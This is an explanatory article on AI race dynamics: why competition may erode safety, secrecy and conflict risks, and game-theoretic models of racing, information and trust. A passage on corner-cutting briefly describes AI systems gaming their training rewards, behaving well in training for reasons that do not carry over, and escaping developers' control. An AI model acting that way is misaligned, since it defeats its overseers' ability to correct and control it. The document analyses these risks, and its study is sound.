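# The dangers of an AI race: how to understand and communicate them, and what makes them better or worse

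## What an AI race is and why it is thought dangerous

An AI race is a competition to develop powerful artificial intelligence first, in which winning is worth so much that competitors have reason to take less care. The goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than that. Many industries compete hard without racing in this sense. According to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a race differs in that being ahead of others brings large gains. Competitors then have a strong incentive to give up other things they value, including safety and openness, for a better chance of leading.

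Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that AI companies may be competing perpetually to stay ahead rather than racing to a finish line, and that the pressure to hurry is much the same. They also acknowledge that the worry about a race assumes coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. In many markets it doesn't, because latecomers copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and overtake it. If AI turned out to be such a market, much of the worry would go away.

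### Companies and states

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete for customers, money and talent. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military power. In practice, these two contests overlap. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes games in which people played out the development of advanced AI. Races arose between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states.

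Keeping the levels apart is useful because people use each to justify the other. A company that wants lighter regulation can point to China, and so can its allies. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", he said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to load developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes this as a routine argument among American policymakers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that merging economic aims with national security also wins companies government patronage.

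The argument also runs the other way. In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited this as a reason for the United States not to pause, treating one firm's investment plan as evidence of a race between nations.

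It is less clear that nations are racing than slogans like President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" suggest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but says it might start if talk of a race takes hold. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies based in the United States.

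### Four dangers

Corner-cutting is the danger that follows most directly from the definition of a race. It means spending less time or effort on safety than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. Testing a model takes staff and time that could go into making the model more capable. If one company trims its testing, its odds of coming first go up and its rivals' odds go down, so they trim their testing too. As Askell and colleagues describe it, the companies end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products.

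Drug companies also profit from reaching the market quickly, but competition doesn't lead them to neglect safety in the same way. One explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made established industries bear much of the cost of their own safety failures. Those pressures are weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

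The results of corner-cutting range from ordinary accidents to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Developers train models partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that do not carry over to the outside world. Finding such faults takes time, and a race leaves developers less of it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, which is also when control methods built for weaker systems are most likely to fail. Experts disagree about how probable loss of control is, but less safety work makes it more likely whatever the starting probability.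 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) accordingly classes race dynamics as an amplifier of other risks.

A race also encourages secrecy, because developers want to protect their leads. They say less about what their newest systems can do, and legislators, journalists and independent researchers are left debating the models already on sale. Rendall and colleagues list this weakening of public debate among the harms of racing, along with the difficulty of cooperating on safety research with a country one is trying to beat. Secrecy can also intensify the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race or pause, with a risk of disaster that rises as the leader's capabilities outrun safety. If internal progress stays hidden for a while, a firm has more to gain by breaking a mutual pause, because it can build a bigger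 lead before its rival responds. But openness has a drawback too. Dafoe suggested that if close races are the most dangerous, leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading to competitors behind them.

An AI race could lead to conflict if the side falling behind attacks to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed state that was losing the race would expect to end up at its rival's mercy. It would be too late to act once the rival's system was finished, so the trailing state would have to act early, with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, and hope that the war stayed small. Better security would keep spies from shrinking the leader's lead, but it would also make an attack more tempting, because the trailing state could no longer catch up by stealing the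 leader's work.

There are good reasons to doubt that a state would carry out such an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that strikes might not end a programme, and that it is hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. War could also start less deliberately. Automated weapons leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and AI capabilities, unlike missiles, are hard to count, so both sides might expect to win.

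Finally, winning could concentrate power inside the winning country. An AI system able to overwhelm foreign armies could presumably also overwhelm opposition at home, giving the few people in charge of it, whether in a company or a security agency, power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely. Some of this danger would exist without a race, but racing adds haste and secrecy, which leave little chance to build checks into the project. This weakens the argument that a democracy should try to win in order to protect democracy.

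Some of these dangers depend on stronger assumptions than others. War and concentrated power, as described here, require the winner to gain a nearly decisive advantage, and serious analysts dispute that it would. The political scientist James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Corner-cutting and secrecy are much harder to dismiss, because they require only that coming first bring some extra benefit.

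### Why a race is hard to leave

The usual explanation for why competitors don't slow down, even if racing is bad for them too, is that they face a collective action problem. All would do better if all cooperated, but each believes that not cooperating is in its own interest. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies can still compete over everything else.

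Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple models of the problem. The table ranks the possible outcomes for one of two competitors, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other competitor's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

| This competitor | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 3 |
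| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 1 | 1 |

If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A side that races gets, say, 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how the United States and China could get stuck in this position, where neither can change course alone without ending up worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains that supporters of racing tend to see the contest this way, then disputes their view.

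The stag hunt is the prisoner's dilemma with the two highest payoffs swapped, so each side does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same. It is named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both sides to race. The stag hunt also has a second, better one in which both hold back.

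A contest moves from one column to the other mainly because of how dangerous the technology is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works this out for superintelligence. Let *W* be the value of winning safely, *D* the size of the loss if the AI escapes control, and *p* the chance that it does. If neither side builds, both get 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is more than 0 only if *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). A government that thinks catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good should therefore match a rival's restraint once *p* passes 10%, or 1% if it thinks catastrophe ninety-nine times as bad. The cost of losing to the rival does not appear in the formula, because it arises only when the rival races. The values in the formula are those of the people deciding, and one commenter on the essay observed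 that a leader who hopes superintelligence will spare them from dying of old age may set *W* very high.

The difference between the games matters for trust and verification. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better to race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Inspection helps only if getting caught has consequences, such as a penalty or the rival's return to racing. In a stag hunt, each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, so reassurance is mostly enough by itself. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be "far from perfect" and still succeed. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival's restraint is above one in nine.

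That result depends heavily on how badly each side expects to fare if the other cheats. If holding back alone means subjugation, and we score it at −50 instead of 0, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side must now be about 86% confident that the other will hold back. So even if the race is a stag hunt, loose verification may not be enough.

The table also assumes equal competitors. Roussel and colleagues instead assume that one state leads, and find conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the laggard sees an opportunity and races. The argument over whether racing is rational centres on which of these models fits the real contest.

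### Where the question came from

Economists and arms race researchers had worked on similar problems for decades. In 2018, Dafoe set out an early research agenda for AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks. He asked how states and companies might avoid a race or end one already underway, and listed four means, from least to most formal. Norms are rough shared understandings of what is unacceptable. Agreements, or "soft law", are more explicit. Treaties contain more detail on compliance and enforcement, and institutions add a permanent body that can settle unclear cases and check what the parties do.

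In the agenda, Dafoe also guessed at when cooperation would be likely. It would help if the parties saw a strong common interest, already trusted one another, agreed on what compliance meant and could verify it quickly, and if neither had much to lose from the other's cheating or much to gain from its own. He thought AI looked unpromising on most of these counts but was more hopeful about two. The parties might see a common interest if they came to view racing as a threat to their existence, and relations between China and the West then seemed fairly cooperative by the standards of past arms races. Those relations have since worsened, but recognition of a common interest has grown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh record that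 the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support.

### Transparency, trust and verification

Dafoe listed trust and verifiability as separate conditions, but they are easily confused with each other and with transparency. Transparency is how much competitors, governments or the public can see of a developer's capabilities, intentions and safety practices. Verification is checking, by inspection, measurement or records, that a party is doing what it promised. Trust is a competitor's confidence that others will act safely when it cannot fully check whether they do.

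A company that publishes a long safety policy is being transparent about its intentions, but outsiders may be unable to confirm that its staff follow the policy, and its rivals may not believe it. Verification can exist with very little transparency. Inspectors might confirm that a closed data centre had stayed within an agreed limit on training and learn nothing else about the work inside. Governments would much prefer that arrangement, but the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to prove compliance tends to expose military secrets as well. Two laboratories whose leaders have known each other for years may trust each other without published policies or inspections, though that trust may not last if one of the leaders is replaced.

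Learning more about a rival can give a company a new reason to hurry, for example if it finds out that the rival is only two weeks behind.

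## A formal model of a race in which safety costs speed

In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a competitor can only race or hold back, but real developers can reduce their precautions a little at a time. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, models this choice of how careful to be. The model explains precisely why a company might take more risks after learning that a rival is close behind, and shows how the danger changes with the number of competitors and how much they mind losing. Several later models of AI races extend it.

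### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a capability, *c*, at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, equally likely. Capability represents the team's talent, money and other resources. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the other teams took.

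A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, the team's enmity, is how much worse it considers a rival's safe success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model and explains that a firm with an enmity of 0.4 regards losing as 40% as bad as disaster. Enmity in this sense needn't involve hostility. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has high enmity even if its staff are on excellent terms with the rival's.

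The maximum capability *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, whatever *µ* is. If *µ* is 10, talent and money usually decide the race and a reckless team gains little. If *µ* is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety.

All the teams choose at once, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

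### How much safety a lead can buy

Two teams each know their own and the other's capability, and the leader's advantage is Δ (delta). If both took full precautions, the leader would win, but the weaker team, the laggard, might not accept that outcome.

Suppose the leader's safety is *s*. To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ. A winner's expected payoff is simply its chance of avoiding disaster, so the laggard would get just under *s* − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the value of the leader's success multiplied by the chance that the leader succeeds. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when

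*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. It chooses that level because it would lose if it were more careful, and being less careful would add risk when it was already winning. The chance of disaster is then 1 − Δ/*e*. When the lead is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

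For example, suppose that the teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and that enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. A higher safety level wouldn't last. If the leader chose 0.7, it would score 0.1, and the laggard could win by choosing 0.49 and scoring 0.11. The laggard's expected payoff would be 0.49, compared with 0.35 from losing. The leader would then cut its own safety to retake the lead, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.4. At that point the laggard could win only with a safety level below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff below the 0.2 it gets from losing.

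The laggard ends up less careful than the leader. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalises the model and shows that the laggard's safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's, or 0.2 in this example. This keeps the scores tied, and ties go to the more capable team, so the leader can't be any more careful without losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players also took more risks when they were behind.

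Since capabilities are random, the lead varies from race to race, and between two teams small leads are more common than large ones. The probability density of a lead of Δ is 2(*µ* − Δ)/*µ*². Multiplying this by the chance of disaster, 1 − Δ/*e*, and integrating from Δ = 0 to Δ = *e* gives the average chance of disaster when *e* is no greater than *µ*:

*e*/*µ* − *e*²/(3*µ*²).

With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, this comes to about 42%. It is lower than the 60% in the example because the average lead is a third, not a fifth, and because a quarter of all pairs are at least 0.5 apart and run no risk at all. Halving enmity to 0.25 lowers the average to 23%, and doubling it to 1 raises it to 67%. Only the ratio of *e* to *µ* matters here, so doubling *µ* has the same effect as halving enmity. (When *e* is greater than *µ*, the average is 1 − *µ*/(3*e*), which approaches certainty as *µ* shrinks.)

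The model is useful for working out whether a change raises or lowers the risk, and why. Its percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because nobody has measured *e* or *µ* for AI companies, and a real company's precautions don't lie on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Enmity and the number of teams

In this model, lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous, whatever the teams know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Bova and colleagues study a more formal method, a "windfall clause", in which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, pledging half the prize would halve enmity, and the leader in the example could then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

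Sharing technology to reduce enmity is risky because it also narrows the lead, and the leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. If sharing halved both, the leader would be no safer than before. If it reduced the lead by a larger proportion than enmity, the race would become more dangerous. This is the logic behind Dafoe's suggestion that leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. If the lead disappears entirely and both teams know it, they take no precautions, since either could win by taking slightly fewer than the other.

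*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about complete sharing. If every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would choose together. The conclusions differ because Gan's labs keep publishing, so a lab that hurries moves everyone forward and never gets ahead, while equal teams in the Armstrong model can still pull ahead by taking risks. Real sharing is usually partial or late, so it doesn't remove the temptation to take those risks.

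Adding teams generally increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the winner has to worry only about the team in second place, which tends to be closer in a larger field. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *µ* for two teams and a sixth for five. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

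Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and if capability matters enough, a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams but about 1.3% for five. With *µ* = 1, it rises from 56% for two teams to 72% for five.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful step would usually be to encourage teams to merge. A crowded field is also more dangerous in models built on other assumptions. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Gan finds that extra labs give each lab a stronger incentive to hurry. If every lab also adds a fixed amount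 of risk, each may respond by doing less research, but the total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated. These models leave out the danger of concentrating power in one organisation, so they don't settle whether mergers are a good idea overall.

### Why more information can increase the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table gives the average chance of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

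| Enmity (*e*) | Weight of capability (*µ*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

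Suppose a team that knows nothing lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won 1 time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it only takes on extra risk, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

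This happens in the table's first row. Suppose both teams are taking full precautions and one considers lowering its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning would rise from 50% to 59.5%, but it would run a 10% risk of disaster whenever it won. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.75 to about 0.74, so it keeps taking full precautions. The other team reasons the same way, so there is no disaster.

Suppose both teams learn that their capabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The laggard now knows that it will lose if both stay fully safe, for a payoff of 0.5. If it alone lowers its safety level to just below 0.8, it is certain to win, for a payoff of almost 0.8. Lowering safety, which was a poor gamble when the laggard didn't know where it stood, is now a sure gain. The leader can work this out too, so it cuts its own precautions in defence. Although neither team's abilities or wishes have changed, they end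 up with the 60% chance of disaster calculated earlier.

Information can also make teams safer. Teams that learn they are far apart have no reason to cut corners, because the laggard can't catch up at an acceptable risk. But in this example both teams were already taking full precautions without information, so learning the gap could only make them less safe. Where teams without information do cut corners, as in the third row, information makes widely separated pairs safer and close pairs more dangerous. Close pairs are common enough that the average risk still rises, from 50% to 67%.

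When each team knows only its own capability, the harm starts with weak teams. A weak team knows it would rarely win by being careful, and the risks it takes matter only if it wins, so it has little to lose by taking them. Slightly stronger teams expect this and cut their own precautions to stay ahead, and still stronger teams respond in the same way. With two teams, each sets its safety at *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is its capability. When *e* is 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses about 0.53, and even a team with a capability of 1 chooses only 0.67.

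Having no information is always at least as safe as having private or public information, but public information is sometimes safer than private information, as in the first row of the table. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private information is more dangerous than public information when *µ* is below about 1.67. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* states as a general rule that more knowledge means more danger, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information can be safer than private information when *µ* and *e* are both low.

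The order changes because the risk comes from different situations. With private information, the winner is reckless only if both teams happen to be weak. With public information, it is reckless if the teams happen to be close. When *µ* is large, doubling it roughly halves the chance of a close race but quarters the chance that both teams are weak.

For AI policy, the comparison between private and public information is more relevant, because developers test their own models constantly and nobody can put them back into complete ignorance. Disclosure rules or better security could change how much developers know about each other, but in the model that knowledge has no consistent effect on risk.

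The information in the model is also only about capability, not about how developers test their systems or what they are trying to achieve. The model is therefore no reason to oppose publishing safety practices. Bostrom, who helped create the model, draws a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He judges openness about safety measures and goals to be plausibly good for both present and future generations, but he does not group openness about source code with them.

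### Which results depend on which assumptions

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the paper in *AI & Society*, they added to the abstract that its lessons hold only if the results persist in more realistic models. The finding that enmity makes the race more dangerous has held up well in later work, and the finding that extra competitors do so has mostly held up, but the result on information is more fragile.

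The model relies heavily on the assumption that the scores alone determine a single winner. In the original version, the slightest advantage guarantees victory, which is why a close rival is so alarming. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a higher score only improves a team's odds, and cutting corners therefore helps less. If luck matters enough, public information becomes safer than private information even in cases where the opposite is true in the original model. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information however much luck there is. Real races may also leave something for the runner-up, such as a smaller share of the market. The model can represent that as lower enmity, but it can't represent a market in which the leader changes repeatedly.

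Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. This can make teams less careful, because losing is less attractive when the loser is exposed to the winner's carelessness. Suppose instead that a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, and that the loser got 1 − *e* in any case. The laggard in the example would be sure of 0.5 if it lost, so it would overtake only if it could win with a safety level above 0.5. The leader could then keep its safety at 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be 30% instead of 60%. In the race modelled in *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster over many rounds, but they may suffer a disaster of their own and lose what they have gained. Harm that falls only on the developer responsible fits a faulty product better than loss of control.

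Companies may also bear less of the harm from a disaster than everyone else does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes that a firm pays for only part of the damage it causes. In the Armstrong model, this would increase enmity, which measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster. If limited liability made a disaster only three-quarters as bad for the company, enmity would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 and the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3, even if the company disliked its rival no more than before. A government that would rather risk catastrophe than see its rival triumph has an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

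The assumption that safety only slows a team down affects how much can be done about the danger. Armstrong and colleagues thought that the technology largely determines *µ*, and that the best hope was to steer research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage. But finding precautions that slow teams less would work just as well. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling *µ*, and the average chance of disaster in the example would fall from 42% to 23%. Precautions that make a product more reliable, and so more useful, might not slow a team at all.

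Delay can also be valuable in itself. In the model by Choi and colleagues, firms can test a system before releasing it and learn from what happens to a rival's. Competition can push them to release too early, but it can also make them wait too long, because each hopes the other will go first and reveal the dangers. Gan's model gives a reason to doubt that slower is always safer. A slower lab learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer operating systems that are already dangerous.

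Each team moves only once, so it can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Racing to Ruin* that the original model therefore can't address whether competitors can see each other's conduct. In their own model, firms can stop developing, and a delay in learning that a rival has stopped can keep both racing when prompt news would not. *Racing to the precipice* deals only with learning that a rival is close behind, which is very different from learning that it has stopped.

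The model also leaves out agreements between teams, although Armstrong and colleagues mention them as a way out of the equilibrium. In the example, an agreement under which both teams took full precautions would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the laggard's from 0.2 to 0.5.

The leader can reduce the risk by acting alone, but only if the laggard believes it will. If the leader quietly adopted full precautions while the laggard stayed at 0.2, the laggard would win and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. If the laggard knew in advance, it could win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would drop to about 20%. This would work less well with more rivals, since the others would still be racing one another. Gan likewise finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule binding every lab, because its rivals slow down only partly.

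An agreement on full precautions would be hardest for the laggard to keep. The leader would have no reason to break it, since it would be winning anyway, but the laggard could raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8 by cheating. As in the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance wouldn't be enough. The agreement would have to impose a penalty large enough to cancel the gain, or give the laggard a larger share of the prize for staying in second place.

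## Later models: information about rivals, trust and enforceable promises

The Armstrong model leaves out several things that affect whether a laggard would keep an agreement to stay in second place. Its teams move only once, so they can't wait for the technology to become safer, watch what a rival does or punish it for cheating. Later models add these possibilities, usually one or two at a time, and show that the earlier findings about close rivals, information and the number of competitors hold only under certain conditions.

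### Waiting until the technology is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to deploy a dangerous technology but can wait until they understand it better. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3 and rises by chance over time. In every period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version offers the best chance of winning but carries the greatest risk of a disaster. At level 3 a state can deploy the technology without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by its enmity, *e*, which is always less than 1.

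In this model, making a technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and both use only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, each state deploys the most powerful version it has at every stage. In this example, cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

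Further advances do reduce the danger, because by then the states are already deploying everything they can. For the same reason, safety research is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies, who would deploy the technology even if it were very dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it might backfire with fully autonomous weapons. Armed forces have held off deploying them partly for fear of horrific mistakes, and a modest improvement in safety might persuade them to go ahead while serious risks remained. Researchers might do better to share a safety advance only once it is large, or to work on a less powerful version of the technology that states could use instead. None of this is an argument against safety work on systems that companies are already selling.

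In this model, a laggard can become more careful when it catches up, whereas in the Armstrong model two teams that know they are equal take no precautions. While the laggard is behind, it has only an immature version and will probably lose if it waits. If it badly wants to avoid losing and the immature version has a decent chance of working, it gambles on it. Once it has drawn level, it can get similar performance from a version it understands better, and it has an even chance of winning if both sides are patient. The leader also has less reason to hurry, since it no longer needs to finish before a desperate rival causes a disaster.

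If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the race becomes more dangerous as it catches up. An outside country that wanted to make a race safer would therefore need to know a lot before helping either side. Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

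### What competitors know about each other

The Armstrong model's warning about information depends on how much luck affects a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this with a number, *m*, called decisiveness. A competitor whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where exp is the exponential function. With a lead of 0.1, a competitor has a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. In the Armstrong model, *m* is in effect infinite, so any lead guarantees a win.

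In the paper's main illustration, where enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6, and safer when it is below. This is because luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile for states that know they are close, so when capabilities are public, both quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, weak states keep taking risks because they can't tell how far behind they are, and luck lets these reckless states win more often.

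In an earlier draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can go wrong too, because losers tend to be less careful than winners and each side can rely partly on the other's precautions instead of slowing down to take its own. For example, if neither state knows its own capability and enmity is 0.5, making them equally responsible for the risk reduces their safety by up to a quarter.

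False information can be worse than either secrecy or openness. Suppose, in the Armstrong model, that a team with a capability of 0.8 faces one with 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. The leader's advantage of 0.5 is large enough for it to take full precautions. If it wrongly believes that its rival has a capability of 0.7, it thinks its lead is only 0.1 and lowers its safety to 0.2. It still wins, but with an 80% chance of a disaster that accurate information would have prevented. Accurate information can also make the race safer because a team that learns how far behind it is may give up.

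Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of overestimating a rival with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when American officials discovered the mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The discovery came too late to end the build-up, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

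Accurate news that a rival is close can also start a race. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking its rivals to do the same. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases show that its mechanisms are possible but not how common they are.

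Developers can disclose more than their capabilities. In his 2017 article on openness, Bostrom separately considers openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, but thinks that sharing code or scientific findings could leave developers closer together when advanced AI arrives. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on a precaution and still be ahead. If publication has cut the lead to one month, the developer could lose the race by taking the same precaution.

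Openness also has the political benefit of making it harder for a small group to keep the power and profits of AI for itself. Emery and colleagues note that Bostrom worried competition might drive developers into complete secrecy, which would prevent proper public oversight. He favours sharing safety techniques and goals, which needn't help rivals catch up. But the model by Stafford and colleagues gives a reason for some caution even there, because a rival that learns a safety technique may deploy AI it would otherwise have held back.

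### Trusting a rival to stop

A company can know exactly how capable its rival is and still not know whether the rival would stop if the company stopped first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that face a constant threat of disaster until both have stopped for good. Each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped, and each suspects that the other may never stop, whatever happens. Trust in this model is how likely a firm thinks its rival is to stop if it stops first.

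With too little trust, both firms race until a disaster happens, because stopping would probably be a useless sacrifice. With moderate trust, both will stop if each expects the other to stop at the same time, but neither will stop first, so they may also race forever. With high trust, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems likely to keep racing until it learns that the firm has stopped.

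Faster monitoring does not always help. A firm that has agreed to stop on a certain date can carry on until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. The sooner it can confirm this, the less it loses by waiting. If both firms wait, neither stops. But when monitoring is even faster, stopping first becomes attractive, because the rival will find out and follow before much harm is done.

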